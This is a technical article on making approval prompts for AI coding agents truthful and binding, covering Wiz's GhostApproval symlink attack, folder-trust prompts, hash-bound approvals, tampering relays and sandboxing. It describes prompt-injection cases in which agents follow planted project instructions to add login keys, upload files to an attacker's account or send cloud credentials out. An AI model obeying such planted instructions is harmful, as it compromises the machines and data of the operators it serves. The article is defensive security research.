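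Weng concludes that a mediator of this kind can choose a point on this trade-off but cannot eliminate it. Better analysis can still improve the trade-off. An earlier version silently passed 15.0% of the abuses, which Weng reduced to 10.0% by detecting writes outside the project, recognizing credential reads by any tool, and inspecting commands nested inside a shell call. Li's ShellPlan goes further by specifying which arguments each trusted program may receive. Caper runs the command first, which removes much of the guesswork, and its record of observed effects could also supply the text of a prompt.

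The 87% figure probably overstates what a real team would experience. The tldr-pages collection includes thousands of tools that most developers never use, while a typical project uses a few dozen repeatedly, so a short trust list written for one project could cover most of its daily commands. Nobody has measured this for the prototype, but a team could do so by replaying its own command history.

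Three of the four conditions depend on parts that Weng assumed but did not build, namely the trusted path and the operating-system controls that would force every action through the mediator. Without those controls, the agent could bypass the mediator, and truthful rendering and binding would not hold. Weng tested the prototype with a stand-in program that described one action while attempting another, not with a commercial agent. The analysis takes 0.056 milliseconds per command on average, but the missing parts would cause most of the delay in a complete system.

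### Where to draw the prompt, and whether it helps

A terminal is a poor place for a trusted path because the approval prompt appears in the same window as text from the model and other programs. Weng considers the path weakest in a plain terminal on a shared machine and strongest through a separate channel. *Approval Laundering* (2026) describes the Verifiable Action Card, which rebuilds the prompt from the pending action and draws it in the browser's own interface, where the agent cannot imitate it. A coding agent that runs inside an editor could do something similar with a native dialog.

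An accurate prompt mainly helps an operator who is already paying attention. In Anthropic's experiment, most testers approved a clearly dangerous command even though it was visible to them. Weng leaves operators' comprehension of prompts to future work.

*Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) offers some evidence about how people might respond to approval prompts, although it tested 15 language models instead of people. When a trusted card described the real action, the models caught 98% of attacks, up from 30%. They also refused 16% of harmless requests that resembled attacks, mostly because of a placeholder left in the test material. Confirming on a second device brought no measurable benefit over a trusted prompt on the same machine. If that also holds for people, which this experiment cannot establish, teams can avoid the expense of a second device. Flooding the approver with requests still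 worked 45% to 60% of the time against a simulated human, so prompts need to be rare even with the card.

### GhostApproval: the right question about the wrong file

A harness can display an action incorrectly even when the model has understood it correctly. The security company Wiz demonstrated this on 8 July 2026 in *GhostApproval*, which covers six coding agents. The demonstration relies on symbolic links, file-system entries that point to another file. A program that writes to a link normally changes the file it points to.

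Wiz prepared a project in which a file that looked like ordinary settings was a link to a sensitive file elsewhere on the developer's machine. In one version, the link pointed to the list of keys accepted for remote login. The project included instructions for the agent to add a line to the settings file. When a developer asked the agent to set up the project, it followed those instructions and added the line to the list of keys.

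Claude Code displayed the prompt "Make this edit to project_settings.json?" Wiz reports that the model's reasoning had already identified the file as a link to something else, but the harness did not include this in the prompt. It printed the path from the tool call, which accurately showed what the model had requested but not where the edit would be written. Printing the full tool call would not have helped, because it did not contain the real destination.

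The other tools failed in different ways, and some never gave the operator a real choice.

| Tool | What the operator saw | Response and state |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amazon Q Developer | An Undo button after the write | Fixed in language server 1.69.0 on 27 May |
| Cursor | A diff that named the link | Fixed in version 3.0 |
| Google Antigravity | A prompt that named the link | Fixed on 22 May |
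| Claude Code | A prompt that named the link | Report rejected; current versions show a warning |
| Augment | No prompt | Acknowledged in February; no announced fix for writes |
| Windsurf, now Devin Desktop | Accept and Reject buttons after the write | Acknowledged in June; no announced fix |

AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) confirms that Amazon Q did not validate symbolic links. Most installations update automatically. Where a company's network blocks updates, developers need at least version 2.20 of the Visual Studio Code plugin or version 4.3 of the JetBrains plugin.

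NVD's *CVE-2026-50549 Detail*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes the Cursor flaw differently from Wiz. According to the entry, Cursor did try to find the real location before writing, but if that failed, it used the original path and wrote without asking. The Hacker News notes that Cursor's advisory credits both Wiz and a separate team at Cato AI Labs, so the accounts may describe two routes to the same flaw. Either way, a harness should refuse the write if it cannot resolve the path.

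According to Augment Code's *What's New* (2026), since 14 September its editor plugins have asked for approval before the agent reads sensitive files, such as private keys and files with "secret" or "credential" in their names. Wiz had earlier used a link with a harmless name to make Augment read a credentials file, so the new rule stops this attack only if it checks the target's name rather than the link's. The release notes do not specify which name it checks, and those from September to late November list no fix for writes through links.

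It is harder to tell whether Windsurf still has the flaw, because the product has changed. *Devin Desktop and the multi-agent future of software engineering* (Wu and Wang, 2026) announced its successor on 2 June, and Cognition's *Windsurf is now Devin Desktop* describes a local agent rewritten from scratch, which may or may not have the same flaw. A team that uses Devin Desktop can check by putting a link in a project to a harmless test file outside it, asking the agent to edit the file through the link, and seeing whether the file changes before anyone clicks Accept.

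The Hacker News found no sign that anyone had used GhostApproval in a real attack. SecurityWeek's *AI Coding Tools Tricked Into Hacking Developer Machine via Decades-Old Technique* points out that Google, one of the six vendors Wiz assessed, owns Wiz. The finding also has support from outside Wiz, since the security company Adversa AI had published the same pattern in May, in tests that also covered GitHub Copilot and Grok Build.

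Version control would not reveal the damage, because the changed file lies outside the project. After working in an unfamiliar project with an unpatched tool, a developer should check the shell startup file, the list of login keys and the agent's own configuration for recent changes.

### Who is responsible for a misleading prompt

Anthropic rejected Wiz's report the day after receiving it, saying it fell outside its threat model, the set of attacks a company commits to defending its product against. Anthropic reasoned that the user had confirmed that they trusted the folder when the session started, and had then approved the edit.

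There is a practical case for this view. A project can contain harmful code in thousands of places, and a developer who trusts it and runs its tests has already given that code a chance to run. The folder-trust prompt sets a clear limit on the vendor's responsibility. Without one, the vendor could have to answer for everything that happens inside a hostile project.

Wiz replies that informed consent requires accurate information. Someone who reads the name of a settings file and clicks yes has not agreed to change who can log in to their computer. Wiz says it does not have the definitive answer on where responsibility lies, but notes that Google, AWS and Cursor all treated the behaviour as a vulnerability.

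Other vendors have taken positions close to Anthropic's. Microsoft declined a Checkmarx report about prompts in Copilot Chat, partly because Microsoft assumes that people review and trust the code they choose to run. According to Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever*, OpenAI closed a report about lasting folder trust in Codex as informational, and Google closed one about Gemini CLI as intended behaviour. Google has fixed a prompt that named the wrong file but declined to change what trusting a folder allows. These positions are compatible because a vendor can leave the decision to the user and still be responsible for describing it correctly.

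Wiz has the better argument about the prompt itself. Trust in the folder might excuse a vendor for failing to detect a hidden danger, but it is a poor excuse for naming the wrong file. The harness asks for approval of each edit because trusting a folder does not mean approving every later edit. The harness can also find a link's real target with a single operating-system call, whereas the operator would have to inspect every file in the project for links.

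Anthropic's Claude Code now includes this repair, a warning about symbolic links. Anthropic told Wiz on 7 July that the warning had shipped in version 2.1.32 on 5 February, nine days before Wiz's report, as a result of internal review. Wiz, however, lists the later version 2.1.42 as affected and says that versions from 2.1.173 onward show the warning. The published accounts do not resolve this conflict. Anthropic disputes the vulnerability but evidently considers the warning worth showing.

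### What folder-trust prompts tell the operator

If accepting a folder counts as consent to everything that follows, the wording of the prompt to accept it matters a great deal. Adversa AI's *TrustFall*, published on 7 May 2026, compared four command-line agents. In all four, a project can define MCP servers, which in this case are programs that run on the operator's machine with the operator's full privileges. They can start as soon as the operator accepts the folder, before the model has done anything.

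| Tool | Mentions MCP servers | Lists them by name | Default answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes | Trust |

Gemini CLI's prompt gives a careful reader the most information. But a project can give its server any name, so a server with a reassuring name like "linter" may not check code style. A better prompt would also show the command that starts each server. All four tools select trust by default, so an operator who presses Enter out of habit grants it.

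Before version 2.1, Claude Code's prompt explained more. It warned that the project's MCP configuration could execute code, and offered three choices: trust everything, trust the folder with MCP servers disabled, or refuse. The version that Adversa AI tested, 2.1.129, asks "Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and no longer offers the middle option. It also says that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files "here". The word "here" suggests that access is limited to the project folder, but an MCP server can read any file the user can. Anthropic has released many versions since May, so a team should check the wording in the version it runs.

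Claude Code handles another dangerous setting more carefully. When a project's settings would bypass permission checks, it shows a separate warning in red, with "No, exit" as the default. Anthropic told Adversa AI that the two settings operate on different surfaces, and that the extra warning is an additional layer of defence and doesn't show that a boundary is missing elsewhere. This may accurately describe the design, but an operator cannot infer it from the screen. Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* reports that Anthropic regards acceptance as consent to everything the project ships, and that Adversa AI disputes only whether the prompt tells people enough.

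Adversa AI recommends a separate prompt for MCP servers that defaults to refusal and requires consent for each new server individually. It also recommends preventing a project's own files from approving its servers. Organizations that use Claude Code can already turn off automatic approval through centrally managed settings, which a project cannot override. An individual developer can install such a settings file too. Adversa AI's chief technology officer told Help Net Security that he rarely sees this done.

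The wording of an approval prompt only helps if someone is there to read it. On an automated build server, Claude Code runs without showing the trust prompt, so a team has to decide beforehand whose changes may reach the agent.

### A specification for a good prompt

These cases suggest the following requirements for an approval prompt:

- Resolved paths. The harness follows every symbolic link, including links in parent folders, and shows the final location. A location outside the project gets a conspicuous warning. If the harness cannot resolve the path, it refuses the action.
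- Full command. The prompt shows what the harness will pass to the shell, including any alias that changes what a command name means. Checkmarx recommends separating the command from its arguments, which makes an unexpected argument easier to spot. The harness must also display any formatting codes in the command as plain text, so that they cannot create a fake ending to the prompt.
- Decoded content. If part of the command is encoded, the prompt shows the original and the decoded text. If the command runs a script, the operator can open the script from the prompt. Anything the harness cannot inspect carries a label that admits this.
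- A description derived from the finished command. The harness writes it only after the command is final. Simple fixed rules are enough for common cases, such as "deletes 14 files". A second model can describe more commands, but text inside the command could influence it. If the prompt includes the agent's own description, it labels it as unverified.
- Limited length. The whole command should fit on one screen. When it doesn't, the harness should ask the model to split it into smaller steps, because cutting it short would hide part of the action. Checkmarx acknowledges that a length limit achieves little on its own.
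- Safe default. Pressing Enter refuses. The harness changes nothing on disk until the operator has answered, so the prompt never serves as an undo button.

A prompt can meet all of these requirements and still fail to show harm that builds up over several steps. Suppose an operator says that customer data must not leave the company. The agent copies customer records into a report, which is allowed, and an hour later asks to upload the report to an outside service. The upload prompt shows the file name and destination, but not that the file contains customer records. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) proposes that the prompt repeat the operator's original restriction word for word, show the exact action as the monitoring software recorded it, and state the combined effect of this action and the relevant earlier ones. The prompt should also link each claim to the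 events that support it and show any gaps in the evidence.

Applied to the GhostApproval case, a good prompt might look like this:

| Line in the prompt | Where the harness gets it |
| --- | --- |
| Warning: this write goes outside the project | Comparison of the real target with the project folder |
| Real target: `/home/ana/.ssh/authorized_keys` | The resolved path |
| Requested as: `project_settings.json`, a symbolic link | The tool call and the file system |
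| Effect: adds a key that can log in to this computer | A fixed rule for known sensitive files |
| New content: the added line, in full | The data waiting to be written |
| You asked: "Set up the workspace" | The operator's own message |
| Agent's description, unverified: "Update project settings" | The model |
| Refuse (default), or allow once | The harness |

Resolving paths, changing the default answer and waiting for approval before writing are small changes to ordinary software, and they would have stopped or exposed every write that Wiz demonstrated. They also add few prompts if the harness already asks about edits. Decoding commands and inspecting scripts take much more work, and Weng's prototype suggests that a harness that does both will still have to label many commands as uninspectable. A team should therefore start with the small changes, then add analysis for the programs its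 agent uses most, so that the label is rare enough for people to take it seriously.

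## Making sure the approved action is the one that runs

An operator can read an accurate approval prompt, understand it, accept it, and still authorize something else. The harness acts on its stored record of the approval, and that record may fit more than the action on the screen. Binding, the last of Weng's four conditions for Consent Integrity, rules this out. *Approval Laundering*, a working draft from September 2026, writes the requirement as an equality:

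action approved = action executed

The equality can fail in three ways even when the prompt was truthful:

- Something changes the action after approval. While the agent waits for an answer, the pending command sits in memory or in a database, and another part of the system can alter it before it runs.
- The approval covers too much. The operator agrees to one command, but the harness records permission for a whole tool, a whole session, or every command that starts the same way.
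- The command stays the same while a file behind it, such as a build script, changes.

### Binding step by step

*Approve What, Exactly?* (October 2026) includes a complete design called Agent Step-Up. Every consequential tool call goes through a gateway, a program on a separate machine that the agent cannot alter. The gateway handles a call as follows:

1. Canonical form. One action can be written in many ways, for example with its fields in a different order or with a relative path. The gateway converts the call into a single standard record of the tool, every argument, the user, the session, the agent and an expiry time. It makes paths absolute, follows symbolic links where it can see the files, and stores a shell command as a list of arguments. It refuses any argument it does not recognize.
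2. Hash. The gateway computes a SHA-256 hash of the record, a short fingerprint that changes if any character of the record changes.
3. Approval. The gateway draws the prompt from the same record. The operator's phone then signs a value that combines the hash with an approval number and a nonce, which is a random value used only once.
4. Refusal on mismatch. When the agent asks to go ahead, it may send the action again. If the hash of this second copy differs from the approved one, the gateway returns an error and runs nothing.
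5. Single use and expiry. The gateway marks the approval as used in one indivisible step, so two simultaneous requests cannot both succeed. It refuses approvals that are too old.
6. Execution. The gateway runs the record it stored in step 1, not the copy the agent sent later.

In symbols, the phone signs `c`, where:

```text
h = SHA-256(canonical record of the action)
c = SHA-256(canonical record of: purpose, h, approval number, nonce, standing permission if any)
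```

The hash prevents the agent from swapping the approved action for another, and the nonce and the single-use rule prevent it from running the same action twice. The canonical form mostly prevents false alarms. Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, which binds approvals in a similar way, writes decimal numbers as Python does, and a checker written in another language would have produced a different hash for three of five sample numbers. Such a mismatch is safe because it leads to a refusal, but it would block legitimate work.

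The paper compared Agent Step-Up with an approval that covers a run or session without naming the action. It scripted four attacks that took place after the operator's approval: changing the arguments, reusing a spent approval, extending a standing permission to a new recipient, and redirecting a link. All four succeeded every time against the session approval and never against Agent Step-Up. This follows almost directly from the design, because an approval that names no action can't be compared with the action that runs. The check is also fast. The gateway took a median of 3.5 milliseconds to answer a call that needs approval and 3.4 to verify the signature, not counting the network or the operator's reading time.

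Many frameworks for building agents lack this check. The paper examined ten and could measure binding, meaning whether the approved action is the one that runs, in eight. The OpenAI Agents SDK, AutoGen's approval for running code, and the MCP Python SDK passed. Google's ADK partly passed, because changing the action after approval required write access to its session database. In LangGraph, Agno, Pydantic AI and CrewAI, another component could change what ran after approval. In five frameworks, a used approval worked again if someone restored an earlier saved state of the run, because the approval had no nonce or expiry.

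These results matter most to a team that builds its own agent, because the audit did not run Claude Code, Codex or Cursor. The frameworks also change quickly, so a team should repeat the test on the version it uses. The simplest test is to pause a harmless action for approval, change one argument in the saved state, approve the action, and see whether it runs with the changed argument.

### What payment rules add

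European payment law solved a simpler version of this problem. According to *Approve What, Exactly?*, a 2018 EU regulation requires the code that authorizes a remote payment to be linked to the amount and the payee. The payer must see both, and changing either must invalidate the code. If a customer approves 40 euros to a bookshop and malware then replaces the bookshop's account number, the bank refuses the code.

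An ordinary one-time code from a phone does not stop an attacker from changing the action after approval, because it proves only that someone has the phone. In the paper's experiments, attackers who did this succeeded every time against one-time codes. A coding agent that asks the operator to type a code before a deployment therefore adds a second device but does not tie the approval to the specific deployment that runs.

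The comparison with payments weakens when an action has more than two important facts. A shell command can have a dozen, and a harmful one may be in an argument that looks minor. In the paper's test of prompts that showed only the payee and amount while still binding every argument, a simulated approver let 20% of attacks through, compared with 6% when the prompt showed everything. The approver's error rates were assumed, so only the direction of the difference is informative. Payment law requires the payer to see the facts the code covers. Applied to a shell command, that rule would mean showing the whole command.

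### Approvals that cover too much

An allow rule such as "any command that starts with `npm run test`" is written before any particular command exists, so there is no single action to hash. *Approval Laundering* therefore splits the equality into two questions. The first is whether the rule covers this call, given who is making it and in which session. The second is whether the call's effects stay within what a reader would expect from the rule's text.

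The paper tested this with Claude Code 2.1.197 on ordinary tasks. No attacker was involved, but each test project contained something that could make the outcome differ from what was approved. The paper also tested a fix called Approval Token. For each approval, a separate program computes a keyed hash over seven fields: the user, the agent, the session, the tool, the arguments, the rule and an expiry time. Nobody can produce this hash without the secret key. Before each tool call, a second program looks for a token that matches the call and refuses the call if it finds none.

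| What differed from the approval | Runs where it happened | With Approval Token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A subagent used the main session's approval | 18 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| A new session used an older session's approval | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| An approved test command read a file the rule did not name | 20 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| An approved commit included an extra file | 9 of 20 | 8 of 20 |
| An approved command name started a different program | 20 of 20 | Not tested |
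| A network request used a tool the operator had not approved | 0 of 19 | 0 of 19 |
| The description left out the file the command touched | 2 of 20 | 2 of 20 |

Some of these figures look worse than they are. A persistent allow rule is meant to work in later sessions, and most people who choose "always allow" probably want that. The paper counts it as a failure because its stated policy limits each approval to one session, so the rate of 20 in 20 mainly confirms that these rules carry over as intended. The test also used an invented identifier for the older session. The subagent result is more troubling because an operator who approves a command in the main conversation may not know that subagents can use the same approval.

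The token check detects a change only if it alters a recorded field. It catches a subagent, which has a different identifier, but it missed the extra file in the commit. The operator had approved `git commit -m "wip"`, and the project contained a hook, a script that Git runs automatically before each commit. The hook added every changed file, including private notes. The command, agent and session still matched the approval, so the token matched too.

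In ten of the other runs, the agent tried a narrower commit that named only the file it had worked on. Claude Code rejected it because its text differed from that of the approved command. Exact text matching therefore blocked the narrower command and allowed the one that also committed the notes.

There is a more direct fix for the case where an approved command name starts a different program. The search path determines which program a name starts, so a harness can look up the program's full location before it shows the prompt, then bind the approval to that location and ideally to a hash of the program file. This check would fit naturally in Li's ShellPlan, which starts programs without a shell.

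The figures come from one harness and one model, and the runs were not fully independent, since summaries of earlier sessions leaked into later ones. An attempt to repeat the study on Codex 0.154.0 failed because the author could not find an approval step for individual commands in Codex's scripted mode, although a configuration mistake may explain this. If there is no such step, the operator's choice of sandbox is the only approval in that mode.

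### When the approved command calls a changed file

The harness has to include in the hash the files that determine what a command does, as well as the command itself. Suppose an operator approves `make build`. The project's `Makefile` tells that command to run `scripts/build.sh`, which puts the finished program in a folder called `out`. Ten minutes later a colleague edits the script to use `dist` instead. The agent then runs `make build` again under the same approval, even though the script has changed.

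| What the harness hashed | Hash after the edit | What happens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The command text | Same | The edited script runs without a prompt |
| The command text and `Makefile` | Same | The edited script runs without a prompt |
| The command text, `Makefile` and `scripts/build.sh` | Different | The harness refuses and asks again |
| The whole project | Different | The harness refuses, and would do so after any edit |

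The colleague's edit is harmless, and the operator would approve it in a few seconds. But the first two checks would have missed a harmful edit in the same way.

In *When the Approved File Is Unchanged*, Hossen (2026) uses the term "authority set" for the files that a run is configured to read. To hash the set, the harness sorts the file paths, hashes each file, writes each path next to its hash, and hashes the resulting list. If a tool loads every file in a folder, the list needs an entry for the folder so that adding a file also changes the final hash. The command must then read the same copies that the harness checked, for instance from a snapshot. Otherwise, a file could change between the check and the run.

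Hossen built a small gate to demonstrate the difference between hashing only the approved file and hashing the files it depends on as well. An approved deployment file called a script, which read its permissions from a third file. After approval, Hossen edited the third file to add administrator rights. The gate ran the deployment with the new rights when it had hashed only the deployment file, but blocked it when it had hashed all three files.

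Such edits are common in normal development. Hossen examined 5,251 commits in 20 public repositories and found 542 that changed a file in the authority set. In 296 of these (54.6%), the approved file stayed the same, so a hash of that file would have missed the change. One repository accounts for 130 of the 296, and without it the share falls to 43.6%. Hossen searched specifically for files that call other files, mostly automated build and deployment workflows, so the share applies to approvals of that kind. A command that reads no other project files does not have this problem.

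Listing the files is the hard part. Hossen asked Codex and Claude Code to choose the set of files and compute its hash. The hash was correct in 61 of 62 records, and the set included every file that mattered in 59. Two of the three incomplete sets were for a deployment with Terraform, a tool that creates cloud resources from configuration files, and they included none of the 42 Terraform files. Both records had valid hashes, and nothing in them showed that files were missing. For that task, the agents chose five different sets in 16 runs.

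The agent's list is therefore useful only as a suggestion. Hossen recommends that the harness compute the hash itself and take the list from something it can verify. Terraform can save a plan that contains the configuration it used, and applying it runs the planned operations. A project can also keep a reviewed list of the files behind each important command. Failing that, the harness can include whole folders, which causes some unnecessary prompts and may still miss a file stored elsewhere.

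### When the command changes before anyone sees it

All of these checks start with the command the harness receives. Some developers connect their agent to the model through a relay, a service that forwards requests to different model providers, often to save money or get around regional restrictions. The relay decrypts each message to forward it, so it can also alter the model's response. If it does, the harness accurately displays the altered command, and once the operator approves it, binding ensures that the altered command runs.

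*Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested what such a relay could do. When five models fixed real bugs in Django, a web framework, the code failed a hidden security check in 69.0% of the tampered cases, against 10.5% without tampering. On a larger set of programming exercises, 99.7% of the tampered solutions that passed the public tests contained the weakness. Passing these tests gave developers no warning, because the tests checked only whether the code worked.

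These rates measure what a dishonest relay can achieve, not how many relays are dishonest. Luo and colleagues cite a separate study of 428 relays sold on public markets, in which nine inserted code into responses and 17 accessed credentials that the researchers had planted. A user has no direct way to tell these relays from the rest.

The proposed repair, sign-c, resembles the signatures that mail servers add to email so that recipients can detect changes made on the way:

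1. The provider reduces the response to the parts that determine what runs, namely the tool calls in order, with their names and arguments, and the reason the model stopped.
2. It signs a hash of these parts together with the session, the turn and a hash of the request. A signature from an earlier turn is therefore useless.
3. A small program on the developer's machine, called a shim, recomputes the hashes and checks the signature before the harness receives the response.
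4. If the signature is wrong or missing, the shim rejects the response.

Signing the whole response would be simpler, but honest relays often reorder fields or change spacing, and each such change would break the signature. The shim has to know in advance that a provider signs its responses, since otherwise the relay could remove the signature. The shim can fetch the provider's public key directly from the provider, or the key can come with the shim's installer. The protection fails if the relay's operator supplies the installer.

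In tests, sign-c rejected every tampered response. It accepted all 694 untampered responses in one benchmark and added a median of 2.97 milliseconds per call. The tests covered reordered fields and changed spacing, but not responses that a relay reassembles from a stream or converts from one provider's format to another's. The signature also doesn't cover the model's prose, so on its own it would not stop a relay from changing the agent's report.

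The main obstacle is adoption. Luo and colleagues ran their own signing gateway and report that model providers do not currently attach such signatures. Until providers do, a team can connect directly to the provider or run its own relay. A direct connection lacks the relay's price and routing advantages but removes this risk without new software.

### What binding costs and what it misses

Strict binding means more prompts. In Hossen's repositories, an approval tied to the full authority set would have expired on 542 of 5,251 commits, or about one in ten. At that rate, a team making 20 commits a day would see about two new prompts a day for each standing approval. The rate ranged from 20 of 1,034 commits for policy files to 131 of 277 for reusable workflow steps. Tying the approval to the whole project would have produced a new prompt after every commit.

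Coding agents can require many more repeat approvals, because editing files is their job. If an approval of `npm test` covered every file the tests read, each attempted fix would cancel it, and the operator would have to approve every test run. Leaving out the source files would avoid this but also miss much of the code that runs. Full binding makes more sense for deployments, releases and infrastructure changes, which run less often and where mistakes do more damage. For routine tests, a sandbox is more practical.

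A carefully limited standing permission can reduce the number of prompts. In Agent Step-Up, the operator can tick "allow similar". The gateway then lets only amounts (up to a cap) and short free text vary, and limits how many times and for how long the permission can be used. Recipients and file paths always stay fixed. On 97 harmless office-type tasks, the designs that tied the approval to the action averaged 0.75 approvals per task and blocked none. But a standing permission also increases the effect of a careless click. When a simulated approver often accepted without reading, attacks that stretch a permission succeeded 70% of the time with the option available, compared with 30% without it.

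Refusals can also stop legitimate work. In six live trials of Approval Token, the check always refused the call that did not match its approval, and none of the sessions then finished its task. The prototype cannot ask the operator again after a refusal. A usable version would need to, with a prompt that shows what has changed since the last approval.

Binding cannot detect anything harmful that was already in place when the operator approved the command. The hook that added private notes to the commit existed before the approval, so a check for later changes would have missed it. To catch it, the harness would have to inspect hooks and scripts before asking for approval, or observe the effects of a trial run as Caper does. Hashes of project files also don't cover downloaded packages, cloud services or anything else outside the project. Nor does binding stop a harmful command that the prompt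 displayed correctly and the operator approved.

The check's security also depends on where it runs. The Approval Token prototype kept its secret key in a file that the agent's user account could read, so an agent that found the key could have produced valid approvals for itself. The key and the approval records need to be under a separate account or on a separate machine that the agent's commands cannot reach.

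## Limiting the harm of a wrong approval

Binding ensures that the approved command is the one that runs, but the operator may have approved something harmful. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* describes such a case, which a researcher at the company staged in February 2026. The researcher emailed a colleague a prompt that looked like routine setup work, and the colleague launched Claude Code with it. One step was to read the file that holds the user's Amazon cloud keys, encode the contents and send them to an outside address. The agent did so in 24 of 25 runs.

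An approver model can do little here because it compares actions with the operator's request, and the operator had requested this action. Anthropic concludes that only limits on the agent's surroundings could have stopped the theft, by blocking the outgoing request or access to the key file. A team that expects some approvals to be wrong can limit in advance which files a command can write, which files it can read, which network addresses it can contact, which credentials it can use, and which backups it can destroy.

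### Files a command can write and read

A sandbox usually lets commands write only to the project folder and a temporary folder. This protects login keys, shell startup files and other projects from changes, but a command can still delete a day's uncommitted work in the project itself. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* therefore recommends committing often and starting each task with no uncommitted changes.

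Some files inside the project, such as Git hooks, are also dangerous to change because other programs run them later without a sandbox. Claude Code's sandbox blocks writes to hooks and Git settings but allows ordinary commits. Codex makes the whole `.git` folder read-only, which is simpler and stricter but prevents sandboxed commands from committing. The code editor Zed also protects the whole folder and does not let its agent request an exception.

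Reads are harder to restrict, since programs load libraries and settings from all over the system. By default, Claude Code's sandbox lets commands read almost the entire computer, including credential files. A stricter setting removes access to the home directory and other folders with user files. OpenAI's Codex lets users block reads of chosen files, and Cursor hides files listed in a project's `.cursorignore`. These limits are useful even when commands have no network access, because if a command prints a key, the harness still sends it to the model's provider as part of the conversation.

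### Network destinations

Turning the network off stops a command from sending data anywhere, but it also stops package downloads and deployments. The usual compromise is a list of allowed domains. In Claude Code, sandboxed commands can reach the network only through a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that checks the host name against the list before forwarding a connection. Most database drivers and plain `ssh` don't connect through proxies, so they fail even when their host is allowed.

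OpenAI follows a similar policy for its own staff. It allows Codex to reach expected destinations, blocks some others, and requires approval for unfamiliar domains.

Allowing a domain can permit more than the team intended. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, has to contact Anthropic's servers to function, so its list of allowed domains includes them. An outside researcher showed that a file in the workspace could contain hidden instructions and an attacker's access key for the same servers. The agent followed the instructions and uploaded other files to the attacker's account. The proxy allowed the upload because the address was approved. Anthropic fixed this with a proxy that also checks which account a request belongs to.

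A code-hosting site such as GitHub carries the same risk, because anyone can open an account there. Claude Code's proxy also doesn't look inside encrypted traffic by default. It relies on the host name the command supplies, and Anthropic warns that a program may be able to disguise its real destination. A short list of narrow domains is therefore much safer than a long list.

### Credentials

A credential is a secret that gives access to a service, such as a password, access key or token. Commands normally inherit the ones in the operator's environment variables and can read others from disk. Claude Code has no built-in list of credentials to protect, so it restricts only the ones that the user or an administrator names. It can block a named credential or mask it. Masking works as follows:

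1. Before the command starts, the harness replaces the credential with a placeholder.
2. The command sends its request with the placeholder in it.
3. The proxy inserts the real credential, but only if the request goes to a host that the user has approved for it.

The command can then use a service without holding the key. The proxy has to decrypt the request to make the swap, and decryption requires an experimental setting. On macOS, Claude Code can mask environment variables but blocks credential files altogether, so tools that log in with those files stop working. On Linux, a user can give a pattern that finds the secret within a file. If the pattern matches nothing, the whole file stays readable by default, so blocking the file is safer when the pattern might miss the secret.

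Codex's cloud version takes a simpler approach. It makes secrets available while it installs the project's dependencies and removes them before the agent starts.

Masking prevents theft of a key but not its misuse. If a masked key has permission to delete a database, the agent can still delete the database by sending a request to an approved host. The key's permissions have to prevent that, so each key should cover only the project and the kind of work the agent needs.

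### How operating systems enforce these limits

Every program must go through the operating system's kernel to open a file or a network connection. A sandbox sets which of these requests the kernel refuses. The limits also apply to any program the command starts, so they don't depend on the harness interpreting the command's text correctly. If `npm test` starts a script that tries to overwrite the login keys, the kernel refuses the write.

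On Linux, Claude Code and Codex run commands through bubblewrap, a tool that gives each command its own view of the file system and a separate network with no connection to the real one. Codex adds seccomp, a kernel feature that blocks chosen system calls. Claude Code offers an optional seccomp filter that blocks local channels to other programs. One such channel leads to Docker, which can give a command control of the whole machine. Cursor combines seccomp with Landlock, a kernel feature that restricts file access.

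On macOS, all of these agents use Seatbelt, which applies a written profile of permissions to a command and everything it starts. Haugland (2026) writes in *Implementing a secure sandbox for local agents* that Cursor chose Seatbelt because virtual machines start too slowly and use too much memory, containers would run only Linux programs, and Apple's App Sandbox would require Cursor to sign every program an agent might run. Apple deprecated Seatbelt in 2016, but Chrome and other major applications still depend on it.

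Windows has no ready equivalent of Linux sandboxing for general developer tools. Cursor and Zed run their Linux sandboxes inside WSL2, Microsoft's system for running Linux on Windows. Claude Code also supports WSL2, but on native Windows it runs commands without a sandbox.

OpenAI built a native Windows sandbox for Codex. According to OpenAI, the first version gave the sandbox its own security identity and used write-restricted tokens, so Windows allowed a write only if the file's permissions also gave that identity write access. This version needed no administrator rights. A later version runs commands under separate local accounts and controls their network access with firewall rules (InfoQ, 2026).

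### Current defaults, and how many prompts they save

The defaults differ most in whether the sandbox is on at all.

| Agent | Sandbox by default | Writes | Reads | Network |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Code, October 2026 | Off | When on: project and temporary folder | When on: nearly everything | When on: asks about each new domain |
| Codex, June 2026 | On | Project and temporary folders, except `.git` and agent settings | User can deny chosen files | Off |
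| Cursor, since version 2.0 | On | Limited; blocks Git hooks and editor settings | Blocks files in `.cursorignore` | Off |
| Zed | On | Project, except `.git` | No default limit | Off |

The Cursor row draws on Cursor's *Agent Sandboxing*, which announced the feature, and on Haugland's account from February 2026. At that time, a third of requests on supported platforms ran in the sandbox, so not every session is sandboxed, even when sandboxing is the documented default.

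When a user turns on Claude Code's sandbox, sandboxed commands normally run without a prompt, even in Manual mode, so the user relies mostly on the sandbox's limits instead of approving each command. Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%. Haugland reports that sandboxed Cursor agents stop 40% less often than unsandboxed ones. In the earlier example of 22,000 prompts a year, those reductions would leave about 3,500 and 13,200. The companies measured different things in different products, so the gap doesn't show that one sandbox is better. Neither figure measures how much harm the sandbox prevented.

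### Running the command before approving it

A sandbox cannot determine whether the operator wanted a file inside the project deleted. Caper is designed for this problem. It runs each command in a snapshot and then keeps or undoes the changes, an approach Wu and colleagues call consequence-aware approval. An approver model reads the conversation, the command and a report of the command's effects, and Caper holds back the command's output until the model has decided. For small text files, the report includes the changed lines. If a program tried to send something, the report also lists what that program had read beforehand. The median report is 0.9 kilobytes, compared with 62.5 kilobytes for the raw trace. An allowed command runs only once, because Caper keeps the result of the trial.

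In one test, the user asked for a database migration with `make migrate`, which also deleted three tables. Claude Code's auto mode let the command run. Caper's report showed that the database file had shrunk from 32 to 20 kilobytes, and the approver blocked the command. The agent then backed up the database and ran only the migration script.

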